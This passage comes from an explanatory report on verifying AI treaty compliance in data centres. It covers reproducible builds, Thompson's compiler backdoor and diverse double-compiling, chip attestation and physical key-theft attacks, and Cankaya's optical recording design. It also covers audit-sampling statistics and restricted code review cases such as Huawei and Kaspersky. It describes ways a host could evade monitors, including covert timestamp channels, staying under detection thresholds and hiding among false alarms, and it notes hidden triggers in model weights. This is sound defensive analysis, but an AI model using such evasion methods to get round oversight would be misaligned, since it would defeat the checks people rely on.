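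The code is open source and about 4,000 lines long. Perry believes it includes the first public version of the Russian function for this kind of proof. The project team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023 and consulted many current and former American officials. The double hash is meant to overcome the Russian government's distrust, but the paper describes no test by that government.

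As with the Swiss shuffle proof, anyone who kept the secret values used to generate the scheme's public numbers could forge proofs, so the two countries would have to generate those numbers together.

The cryptography also can't show that a passport describes a real warhead. The scheme relies on the countries' own inventory databases, which Perry expects to be accurate because a country that kept false records would risk losing track of its weapons. A government determined to hide a few warheads might accept that risk, so inspectors would still need to visit storage sites and compare what they found with the records.

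## How can a rival know that a device runs the published code?

Perry's scheme can't show that a digital record matches a real warhead, and published code has a similar limit. Auditors may find nothing wrong with the source code of a data-centre device while the box in the rack runs a different program, or runs the right program on a doctored chip. Several steps separate the text that auditors read from the machine that sends the reports, and someone has to check each one:

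| Step | What could go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to program | The supplier adds something before compiling | Compile the source again and compare the results |
| The compiler itself | The compiler adds something the source doesn't contain | Check the compiler with an unrelated one |
| Program to running device | The host installs a different program | Ask the chip for a signed report of what it is running |
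| Chip design to chip | The factory or the host alters the chip | Take sample chips apart |

### Comparing two builds

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because compilers may record the time or a folder name, or process files in a different order. These differences are harmless, but they could hide a harmful one. A *reproducible build* avoids such differences. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate an exact copy of the program, bit for bit.

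Suppose an American firm supplies the hashing program for the data-centre device. A Chinese laboratory downloads the public source code, compiles it on its own computers and hashes the resulting program. It then hashes the program that the firm installed on the device. If the two hashes match, the programs are identical. If the firm had added even one instruction, the second hash would be completely different. The laboratory computed both hashes itself, so it doesn't need to trust the firm's word.

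Large projects can now do this routinely. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, would block new packages that its tests couldn't reproduce. It's FOSS reported that, among packages that run on any type of processor, 23,731 passed and 414 failed, a success rate of 98.3%. A small verification program should be easier to reproduce.

Other software collections are harder to verify. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that outsiders could fully verify between 25% and 80% of sampled packages, depending on the collection. Publishers often had not kept enough information about the original build for anyone to repeat it. A verification tool's supplier would therefore have to publish the exact compiler version and settings along with the code. British reviewers who inspected Huawei's source code struggled for years to match it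 to the company's products.

Someone also has to rebuild the program, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that very few independent parties do so, even for important programs that are already reproducible. Rival governments have more reason to do it than most users, but they would have to start from the same source code that the auditors read. Rebuilding from the XZ download package would have reproduced the backdoor hidden in it.

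### A backdoor that appears in no source code

Matching hashes prove little if both laboratories used the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, demonstrated this problem in a prize lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing version to compile the next one, and Thompson's trick relied on this.

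Thompson began with a harmless example. Programmers write `\v` for a character called the vertical tab, whose code number is 11. To make the compiler translate `\v`, he wrote the number 11 into its source and compiled it. The new compiler could translate `\v`, so he then replaced the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. The number was no longer in the source, but every later version of the compiler would get it from the version that compiled it.

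He used the same method to hide a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. He also made the compiler recognise its own source code and reinsert both changes whenever anyone recompiled it. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, and recompiling both programs would not remove the backdoor.

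Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. Wheeler also explains how to detect it, developing an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. Suppose the parties have a suspect compiler, A, along with its source code, and an unrelated compiler, T:

1. They check that A, when it compiles its own source, produces an exact copy of itself.
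2. They compile A's source with T. The result, B, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
3. They compile A's source again, this time with B, and compare the result with A bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of its source, A and B are two translations of the same code, so they should produce the same output from the same input. The final result should therefore be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T should not have copied it into B, and the final result will differ from A.

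The compiler used for checking, T, may be slow and may even have its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect the comparison. Rivals are well placed to use this method, because China could check an American compiler with a Chinese one, and vice versa. A backdoor would escape detection only if both compilers inserted the same one.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation, proves that diverse double-compiling works under stated assumptions and tests it on four compilers, including GCC, one of the most widely used, and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler. But recreating the copy of GCC that came with Fedora Linux was difficult, even with help from Fedora's sponsor, Red Hat, because distributors don't always record how they built a program.

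An attacker could also hide the trick in the operating system or in another tool that handles the program. Wheeler's solution is to treat all of these as part of the compiler and check them together, which is much easier for a device with very little software. The method also shows only that a program matches its source, so Åkesson's rigged warhead checker would pass because its backdoor was in the source.

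### Whose signature vouches for the software?

An inspector who knows the correct hash still has to check that the device is running that program. In *remote attestation*, the device reports which programs it has loaded. When the device starts, a protected part of its chip hashes each program before the program runs. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes with a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops the host from replaying an old report. The inspector then compares the hashes with those from the reproducible build.

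The signature is convincing only if the key belongs to a genuine chip, and the inspector has to rely on the manufacturer's certificate for that. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that it kept on an ordinary computer, and that computer could then sign a report naming any software as the code it was running. A government might order a manufacturer to do this. If Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre full of American chips, they would be relying on an American company's certificates to show that an American host wasn't cheating.

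Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the best-known public system of this type, announced in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for a phone. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple promised to publish every compiled program in the log for inspection, and outsiders can detect if Apple removes an entry. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offered source code for some important components, software for testing the system on a Mac, and bounties of up to $1 million.

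Outsiders have since found flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one for which Apple paid its discoverer, Drinor Selmanaj, $150,000. It let an attacker write files with full administrator rights and redirect data about the system's AI activity, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). Attestation can't detect a flaw in approved software, because the server is running exactly the program it reports.

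In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia, Intel and Google chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple will publish the compiled programs for these servers too, and will phase in the full set of protections over the summer. For the components that could do the most harm, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent manufacturers, because a thief or a corrupt employee would find it harder to subvert two companies than one. This would reassure Beijing much less, since the American government has authority over all these companies.

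The security blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, from flyingpenguin, objects that Apple doesn't provide a reproducible build, so outsiders can study the compiled programs that Apple's servers run but can't confirm that the published source code produced them. The post also cites an audit of a similar system for WhatsApp, in which the security firm Trail of Bits found eight serious flaws. Each flaw let a server pass attestation even though the hashes didn't cover everything that mattered.

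AMD's server processors can encrypt a customer's data in memory so that the company running the data centre can't read it. In August 2023, AMD (2023) published source code for the firmware that controls this feature. Google had already reviewed AMD's security firmware in private, with access to the source code and sample chips. Forshaw (2022) reports that the reviewers found 19 problems, which AMD fixed.

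The licence allows people to assess the code, but AMD does not accept contributions. One public release corresponds to version 1.55.25 for the fourth generation of the processors, so auditors would still need the matching source for any other version or generation. A reader commenting under Phoronix's *amd publishes sev firmware as open source* noted that the processors run only firmware that AMD has signed, so owners can't install a copy they compiled themselves. In an inspection, this restriction would make it harder for the host to install doctored firmware, but it would not prevent AMD from signing doctored firmware itself.

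### When the attacker owns the building

Attestation works best when a cheater has no physical access to the machine. Since 2025, several academic teams have published attacks in which someone fits a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts data before sending them to memory, but the same data stored in the same place always produce the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches the connection can learn to recognise them. With equipment costing about $1,000 or less, researchers recovered the keys that some Intel server processors use for attestation.

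A host that stole a chip's signing key could use an ordinary computer to sign reports that pass verification but describe software the computer wasn't running. Chip companies generally say they didn't design these features to resist physical attacks and that data-centre owners should keep intruders out. That advice is reasonable for a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but it doesn't help an inspector, because the owner is the party under suspicion and has months to attack the machine.

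Apple plans for attackers who can defeat some of a chip's protections. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors further checks in the data centre. Apple has commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over how servers enter service. If an attacker compromises a server anyway, Apple's system prevents the attacker from directing a chosen person's requests to it. This limits the harm to any one user, but an inspector has no similar protection when the host can tamper with the device that produces the evidence. Signed reports would be useful in an agreement only alongside guards, cameras and seals that both sides accepted.

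### Checking a chip against its design

Rivals could also publish the chip's design, but a factory can change a chip in ways that an ordinary inspection would not reveal. Manufacturers add tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to control how silicon conducts electricity. In 2013, researchers showed that altering the dopants in a few transistors could weaken a random number generator without adding any parts or moving any wires. The generator's output still passed standard statistical tests. If a verification device used such a generator to make its keys, someone who knew about the change could guess those keys.

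Other researchers later saw dopant changes with an electron microscope after stripping the chip down to the right layer. But stripping a chip destroys it, and a modern chip has billions of transistors. Wheeler lists other obstacles to comparing a chip with its design. Real chips have small defects, so an exact comparison would raise many false alarms. Factories also adjust layouts without telling even the chip's designers how, and contracts may forbid designers to see the details of components bought from other firms.

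Wheeler adds that even if one chip passed, the next one from the same factory might not. Software is easier to check because anyone can quickly hash a second copy. Dismantling randomly chosen devices would therefore reveal much less about modern chips than about the Apple IIe's simple processor, which is far too slow for this job.

Two open projects have made part of the problem easier. OpenTitan, which Google launched with partners in 2019, publishes the design of a small security chip that stores a computer's cryptographic keys and checks its software at startup. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making the chips in 2025. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, publishes the design of a similar security block that manufacturers can build into larger processors. Its first full version came out in 2024, and a later one adds digital signatures meant to withstand attacks by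 quantum computers.

Auditors on both sides can search these designs for backdoors, which they can't do with most security chips. But the factories' component libraries and manufacturing data mostly remain secret, and the company that makes each chip still controls the certificates for its keys. The projects would help a government buy a better chip from a supplier it already trusts, but they don't let it confirm that a rival's factory followed the published design.

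### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Naci Cankaya, an AI verification researcher, thinks engineers should largely stop trying to build such a chip. In the draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya argues that arms-control researchers spent three decades looking for electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Cankaya proposes that each side use its own computers and that both sides inspect the simple optical parts that carry data between them.

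The most important part is a splitter, which can be as basic as two glass fibres fused together. Light that enters one fibre comes out of both, so each side receives the same signal. The splitter has no electronics to tamper with, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. There are also one-way links, with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so the receiving computer can't send anything back. If either side doubts a part, it can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

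Suppose a customer asks an AI model in an American data centre to summarise a contract, and China is the inspector:

1. The question arrives through an optical fibre, and a splitter copies it to a Chinese recording device. The device hashes all the traffic in slices, including the model's answer on its way out, without working out where one message ends and the next begins.
2. The device sends out its hashes, and another splitter gives the Americans a copy. They compute the same hashes from their own record of the traffic and confirm that the device sent nothing else.
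3. American equipment converts the light carrying the hashes into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on at different times. This removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. The Chinese device gets a copy of the outgoing signal so that it can check that the Americans didn't alter the hashes.
4. The Americans store the traffic, along with a list showing which hashes belong to which question.
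5. Later, China selects the hashes for the contract question and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed room in the data centre.
6. The Americans supply the question, the answer and everything needed to repeat the calculation. This includes the model's weights, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together, which can affect how they round numbers.
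7. In the sealed room, an American computer, a Chinese one and a third party's each check the data against the hashes, rerun the model and judge whether the agreement allowed this model and this use.
8. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, both governments receive the result, which normally contains only the hashes that passed.

If the Americans can't produce data that match the hashes, they fail the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree, and the room then releases no result. A Chinese computer rigged to disagree at chosen times could leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

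Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex to trust fully, even from a friendly supplier. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side pair a fast, untrusted machine with a small, trusted one. The small machine sends the question to the fast one and checks the answer that comes back against the recorded answer. It never shares the recorded answer, so a corrupted fast machine can't copy it to fake a match.

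### How many requests must inspectors check?

A data centre may handle billions of requests a day, but the number of checks needed doesn't depend on that total. If a share $p$ of all requests breaks the rules, the chance that $n$ random checks all come back clean is

$(1-p)^n$

If 1% of requests are violations, the chance that 300 checks find none is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So if 300 checks find no violations, the inspector can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 1% of requests. More generally, after $n$ clean checks the inspector can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about $3/n$, because $(1-3/n)^n$ is close to 5% for any large $n$.

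| Random checks, all clean | Upper limit on violations (95% confidence) | Chance of catching violations that make up 0.1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

A small percentage can still be a lot of forbidden work. Cankaya's example is a group of 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. One per cent of that is 170 million, and even after 10,000 clean checks, about 5 million requests a day could still be forbidden. The rule is good at limiting violations that must be large to be useful, such as running a banned model for thousands of staff, but poor at catching a single dangerous request.

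The rule also assumes that the checkers recognise every violation they sample. If they recognise only half, 300 clean checks put the upper bound on the violation rate at 2% instead of 1%. The checkers can't sample work that never passes the recording device, and Cankaya leaves the search for secret data centres to other methods.

False alarms cause more trouble. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is straightforward, but judging whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose may require another AI model, which will make mistakes. Commenters on Cankaya's draft warned that a cheat could hide among these mistakes. If inspectors made 10,000 checks a day and one in 1,000 innocent requests set off an alarm, they would get about ten false alarms a day. A host that cheated on 0.03% of requests would add three more, but chance alone would produce 13 or more alarms about one day in five.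 Over a month, inspectors could notice the extra alarms only if they knew the normal rate precisely.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the computers in the sealed room, so that no Chinese machine would handle American data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Three such chips could produce more than 300 proofs a day. A model 100 times larger might need about 30 chips, if the time per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far. One obstacle is that these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, and nobody has worked out how to reproduce the rounding exactly inside a proof.

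### What the two sides would still have to share

Under this design, each government could keep its own chips' circuits secret but would have to share the rules of the calculation. The Americans can check the Chinese recording device only if they know exactly how it divides and hashes the traffic. All the computers in the sealed room have to produce identical results, so their builders need the same specification for rerunning a model and reporting the outcome. Both sides would also have to approve the software that checks whether a use was allowed. A host that has read this software could look for ways around it, but inspectors could later re-examine the stored records with better software that the host hadn't seen when it cheated.

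The optical parts and the physical layout must also be open to inspection. Reproducible builds and compiler checks are still useful for any software the sides share, but they matter less than they would with a single common device, because a corrupted program on one side's computer should lead to a disagreement. As with Aarne and Petrie's paired processors, this works only if the computers don't all have the same flaw.

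Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls the document a working draft and lists dozens of open questions, including how to install the equipment securely and how to power it without giving it a hidden way to communicate. Engineers are still testing whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest connections in a data centre. The host might also send data past the recording device by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. Even a few bits could matter in the sealed room, where the inspector's computers handle the host's most valuable secrets.

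It is also uncertain how much computation can be rerun exactly. Cankaya has reproduced a small language model's calculations bit for bit, but one commenter argued that extending this to all the software used for training would be a "re-engineering nightmare". Cankaya suggests starting with reruns of requests to finished models. That would suit an agreement that banned training at certain sites, since inspectors would only have to confirm that the recorded traffic came from permitted requests.

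The design also needs engineers in both countries, because neither side can build the other's half. After a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that technical demonstrations were still at an early stage. The participants found that a community working on AI verification for treaties was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China.

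## Would showing the code only to the rival be enough?

Under Cankaya's design, the two governments would share specifications and software with each other but wouldn't have to publish them. Each could let the other's engineers read the code in a guarded room. This is *restricted review*, in which only chosen people can inspect code or designs, under agreed conditions.

A good restricted review can give the rival more than publication would. Reviewers can question the designers and handle sample hardware, as Google's did when they found 19 problems in AMD's security firmware. The supplier can include components that it licenses from other firms and has no right to publish. Criminals and third countries don't see the code. In Anderson's model, hiding the source code from attackers but not from auditors divides the rate of successful attacks by λ, so the rate falls to a fifth if λ is 5. The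 engineers can also repair a flaw before anyone outside the review hears of it.

Showing the code only to the rival might be enough if the two teams of engineers were the only people who had to trust the tool. But the engineers have to persuade their governments, which have to persuade legislatures, allies and the companies whose buildings will house the device. Most of these people would never see the code. Governments and companies have tried this kind of restricted review on several contested products since the 1990s, with mixed results.

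### Huawei's code in Banbury

In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, oversaw the technical work until its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over. From 2014, the centre also had an oversight board, with a British official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. Every year, the accountants Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

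When the staff found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but they could delay giving Huawei the details if the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, as they did in 2019. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the centre may have let Britain examine Huawei more closely than any other supplier.

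In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board at first advised that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. But the centre still hadn't shown that the code in Banbury was the same code running in British networks.

It had first tried in 2011, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending only part of the source code. Huawei sent all the code again by December 2017. Every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018*, so the reviewers had spent years studying incomplete programs.

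Even with all the code, the reviewers couldn't recreate Huawei's products, because their build process gave inconsistent results. Engineers from both sides worked on four products and got one to build repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. In 2018, the board said it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

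The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* says that Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier work and that some of its tools produced different output each time. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the reviewed code was the code in use. The centre, which had 38 staff at the end of 2018, evaluated 39 products that year and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, including basic errors such as default passwords.

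The NCSC did not think that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. Huawei (2019) went further and presented the report as proof that its equipment had no backdoors, but reviewers who can't match the code to the equipment can't rule out a backdoor.

By the end of 2019, eight years after the first attempt, the centre had matched eight builds to their source code. The matching was still a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the centre had to study all five. Huawei said the versions belonged to a global product line but gave no evidence, so the centre couldn't rely on research done abroad. When Huawei fixed one group of critical flaws, its programmers added a command that switched off other protections.

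In its *Annual Report 2021*, the HCSEC Oversight Board credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability that HCSEC had reported during 2020, but saw no overall improvement in quality. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine.

After that, the public reports stopped. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had decided not to publish. The centre kept working, but outsiders could no longer follow its findings.

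### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

The government knew about most of these problems in January 2020, when it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer part of the 5G network while keeping it out of the sensitive core. Its security experts thought they could manage the risk.

In May, the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from obtaining chips it had designed if they were made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that this would affect the centre directly, because the centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was under sanctions. Huawei could no longer send the centre the affected products or their designs. Huawei would also have to redesign its equipment with new and untested tools. The NCSC warned that gaining confidence in the result would be extremely difficult and "may be impossible".

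On 14 July 2020, ministers banned purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) records that 35 operators later received legal orders to do this. Fortune (2020) described the ban as yielding to pressure from Washington and from many Conservative members of parliament. That pressure is hard to separate from the official reason for the ban, US sanctions on Huawei, because the sanctions were part of the pressure.

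Britain did not ban Huawei over hundreds of flaws, but it did within two months of losing confidence that it could check future equipment. Review therefore seems to have been a condition for using Huawei's products, though never a guarantee. For years it also gave ministers a way to defend a choice that suited them, because excluding Huawei was expensive and there were few other suppliers.

The sanctions showed that a government can block restricted review by blocking the transfer of code. Huawei and the NCSC had to move the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running. Review of a published design is harder to block this way, because American export controls generally don't cover information that is already public.

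### Kaspersky and the power to update

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software. Governments, regulators and business customers can apply to read the source code there and check that it compiles into the released product. Kaspersky later opened similar centres in other countries. No visitor has publicly reported finding a backdoor, although Kaspersky sets the conditions under which they see the code.

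In June 2024, the United States banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity software to Americans. In its *Final Determination* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether Russia could use the products to harm the United States, and its reasoning hardly depends on what the existing code does. Kaspersky did not dispute that Russian law obliges it to help the FSB, Russia's security service. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, and Kaspersky can change daily what its software searches for. The bureau added that the company could install malicious software or withhold updates from chosen customers.

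Kaspersky's *A shield of trust* offered more inspection, proposing that an independent organisation, reporting to a local regulator, regularly review the company's updates and the development of its code. Kaspersky complained to SecurityWeek that the department had based its decision on geopolitics and "theoretical concerns" instead of evaluating the products. The company was largely right about the method, but that doesn't make the decision unreasonable. The bureau was worried about what Moscow might order in future, which a review of today's code can't show.

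Kaspersky had until 29 September 2024 to stop sending updates. That month, it used its access to remove its antivirus from many American customers' computers and install another company's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had announced the change by email, but some customers were surprised to find a program they hadn't chosen. The switch was apparently meant to keep them protected, but it also showed how much a supplier can do through an update, even when reviewers have approved the earlier code.

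### The Clipper panel checked the cipher

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The government would hold a copy of every chip's key. At the start of each call, the chip would send a block of data that police could use with the chip's key to decrypt the conversation.

The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it. They had only a few weeks and relied heavily on the NSA's own analysis. In July 1993, they reported no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by a shortcut and said its strength didn't depend on secrecy.

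Their opinion of the cipher has held up, but narrowly. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. Nobody has extended it to the full cipher. A buyer in 1993 could not have known that the safety margin was so thin.

The flaw that embarrassed the government was in another part of the system. A receiving chip accepted a call only if the caller's block of data passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, working with a prototype device, found that he could fool the check by trying random blocks until one passed. He didn't need to know how Skipjack worked. One random block in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, will pass by chance, and at 38 milliseconds per attempt the search took about 42 minutes on average.

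A caller who had found such a block could use the government's strong cipher while the police recovered nothing. The flaw let people appear to comply when they had not, as a verification backdoor would. The panel's July report covered only the cipher, so it could be correct and still falsely reassure buyers about the whole system. A restricted review of a data-centre device could fail in the same way if one government defined the reviewers' task too narrowly.

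Few people bought Clipper phones in any case. The public objected mainly to the government keeping the keys, and no review of the cipher could have changed that.

### When the reviewer is the likely attacker

Restricted review can also alarm the supplier's own government. In October 2017, Reuters revealed that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian contractor, Echelon, examine the source code of ArcSight, a program that the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. HPE needed a certificate to sell ArcSight to Russian government customers, and Echelon did the review for a Russian defence agency in 2016.

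HPE said that it supervised the review at one of its own sites outside Russia, that no code left the building and that the reviewers found no backdoors. Reuters found no evidence that Russia had used the review for hacking. But reviewers can remember a weakness without copying any code, and former American intelligence officials worried that Moscow might have learned how to stop the Pentagon's alarm system from detecting an attack.

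Congress responded in August 2018 with a law that requires suppliers to tell the Pentagon if they have let certain foreign governments review their code. The Pentagon didn't propose detailed rules until November 2024. The law exempts open-source software, which makes sense because publication gives a foreign government no special access. An American company that showed a verification tool's code only to Beijing might have to explain this to the Pentagon before selling the Pentagon the same code, and would have less to explain if it published the code for everyone.

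### Restricted review and publication compared

| | Restricted review | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Number and independence of reviewers | A few people whom the parties choose, such as 38 staff in Banbury or five on the Clipper panel | Anyone, including neutral experts, though perhaps nobody will bother |
| Exposure to attackers | The rival sees the code, but others don't unless it leaks | Every attacker sees the code |
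| Credibility to outsiders | They must trust the reviewers and whoever releases the findings | They can test a reported flaw themselves |
| Repeating the check after an update | The supplier has to grant access again and may be late | Anyone can check the new version at once |

Restricted review has one clear advantage in staffing, because the parties can pay competent people and make sure they read the code. But the two governments could each pay a team like the one in Banbury and still publish the code for anyone to read.

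The host sees a verification tool's code either way, so restricting review would mainly keep out freelance hackers and the neutral researchers most likely to report a flaw that the host wanted to hide. Secrecy still helps if third countries might sabotage the agreement.

Credibility matters most when the two governments disagree about whether a flaw is real. If the code is secret, outsiders have to decide which government to believe, and both have a stake in the answer. A neutral team with the same access would help if both governments trusted it and let it publish its conclusions. British ministers stopped releasing the public reports from Banbury, so the agreement itself should guarantee the team's right to publish.

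Updates make the difference larger. The centre in Banbury aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. If a product changed every three months, this might cover only one version in eight. Huawei also missed the agreed deadline for six of the centre's nine hardware requests in 2020, although the board said this didn't harm the centre's work. With public code and reproducible builds, a laboratory could recompile every version and run an AI search for flaws on the day it was released.

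Restricted review would remain useful as a first step before publication, and for anything that the parties can't safely publish.

### Does inspection change political decisions?

Governments have often rejected foreign technology that they were free to inspect. China has treated American software much as the United States treated Kaspersky's. Microsoft began showing the Chinese government the Windows source code in 2003, but in 2014 China excluded Windows 8 from a government purchase of computers.

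Openness seems to matter more in technical bodies. ISO accepted China's SM4 cipher after its designers explained it, and rejected the NSA's Simon and Speck for one standard after the agency had been evasive. But a country that votes for a cipher at ISO doesn't have to use it, so it risks less than a government that lets a rival's device into its data centres.

The cases suggest that inspection helps a government justify an agreement it wants, but does little to persuade a government that doesn't want one. They are too few and too different to prove this, and most involve commercial products that the buyer could replace. Two governments that wanted to limit AI would have no substitute for each other's compliance, so they would have more reason to make inspection work.

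American worries about Chinese AI models mix different fears together. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, yet some members of Congress have proposed barring the government from using Chinese models. Critics fear hidden functions, but they also fear dependence, since a company that builds its products on a model may need a long time to replace it.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that openness doesn't build trust, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model easy to audit. Anyone can download these models and run them on computers with no connection to China, but nobody can read billions of weights line by line as they could a short hashing program. Testers can study how a model behaves, but a hidden function might respond only to a phrase that they never try. The fear of dependence is separate, because it would apply even to a model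 with no hidden functions.

The same distinction applies to verification tools. Inspection can answer only some of the fears about a rival's device, but the parties can design the tool and the agreement to reduce the others:

| Fear | Can inspecting the code answer it? | What else the parties could do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has a hidden function | Largely, if reviewers can match the code to the device | Pay several independent teams to search |
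| A future update will add one | No | Require both sides to approve every update |
| The supplier's government will order it to interfere | No | Give the supplier no access to the device after installation |
| The supplier will withdraw spare parts or repairs | No | Let each side build and maintain its own version |

Huawei and Kaspersky couldn't offer most of these safeguards, because a phone network needs frequent repairs from its manufacturer and antivirus software is of little use without updates on new threats. A device that only hashes traffic, however, could run the same short program for years.

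Unlike restricted review, publication would also help with the last fear. If an American supplier stopped supporting the tool, Chinese engineers who had only read its code in a guarded room would have no copy to work from. With a published design and permission to reuse it, they could maintain the tool themselves, if they could still obtain suitable chips.

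## Which parts of an AI verification system could be published?

Besides the recording device's program, a system for checking a data centre includes rules, keys, building plans and reports of successful attacks, and some of these would be dangerous to publish. In the table below, the cheat is usually a host with forbidden work to hide, and the host will see much of this material whether or not the parties publish it.

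| Part | What a rival gains by reading it | What a cheat gains | Would it stay secure after publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and specification | Can check what every message may contain, and build its own version | Learns which traffic the device records | Yes |
| Design of the recording device | Can look for hidden transmitters and compare a sample device with the drawings | Can practise tampering on a copy | Yes, if guards and seals protect the device |
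| Hashing and comparison code | Can read all of it and recompute every output | Very little | Yes |
| Software that reruns AI work | Can confirm that its own machines give the same answers | Can look for bugs and for differences that the software tolerates | Yes, if the answers must match exactly |
| Compliance-screening rules | Learns what the agreement forbids and what the program reports | Can test disguises in private | The rules would, but the program that applies them might not |
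| Detection thresholds | Can judge how much cheating might go unnoticed | Can stay just below them | Only if cheating below them does little harm |
| Keys and the random choice of what to audit | Nothing it needs before the audit | Can forge reports, or falsify only the records that nobody will check | No |
| Site layouts | Can confirm that no cable bypasses the device, but also learns the site's weak points | Little, since the host knows its own building | No |
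| Red-team findings (reports by testers who play the attacker) | Learns how far to trust the system | Gets a list of attacks that worked | Usually, once engineers have repaired the flaws |

### Recording and rerunning the work

The specification is the easiest part to publish, and outsiders can find flaws in it before anyone writes code. For example, they could notice that a recording device that sends timestamps might leak data. Nobody could check the last digits of a very precise time, so a rigged device could use them to carry stolen data. Three such digits in each of a million daily reports could carry about 1.2 million bytes a day. In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the device therefore sends no timestamps, and the two sides record the time themselves when each hash arrives.

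Cankaya's draft also calls for the recording device to use fixed circuits that read each data packet's addressing information but never interpret its contents. Such a simple device needs little code. The draft cites TrustGuard, a prototype that checks a processor's work before releasing any output. Its checking unit took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which auditors can read in full, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

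The software that reruns AI work is larger and has to handle company secrets, such as the model's weights and any code the company wrote to make its chips faster. The general program can be published while these inputs stay in the sealed room.

Publication is riskier if the program accepts answers that are close but not exact. A host that knows how much difference the program tolerates can hide information within that margin. Exact matching prevents this, which is one reason Cankaya prefers it.

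### Rules that a host could study

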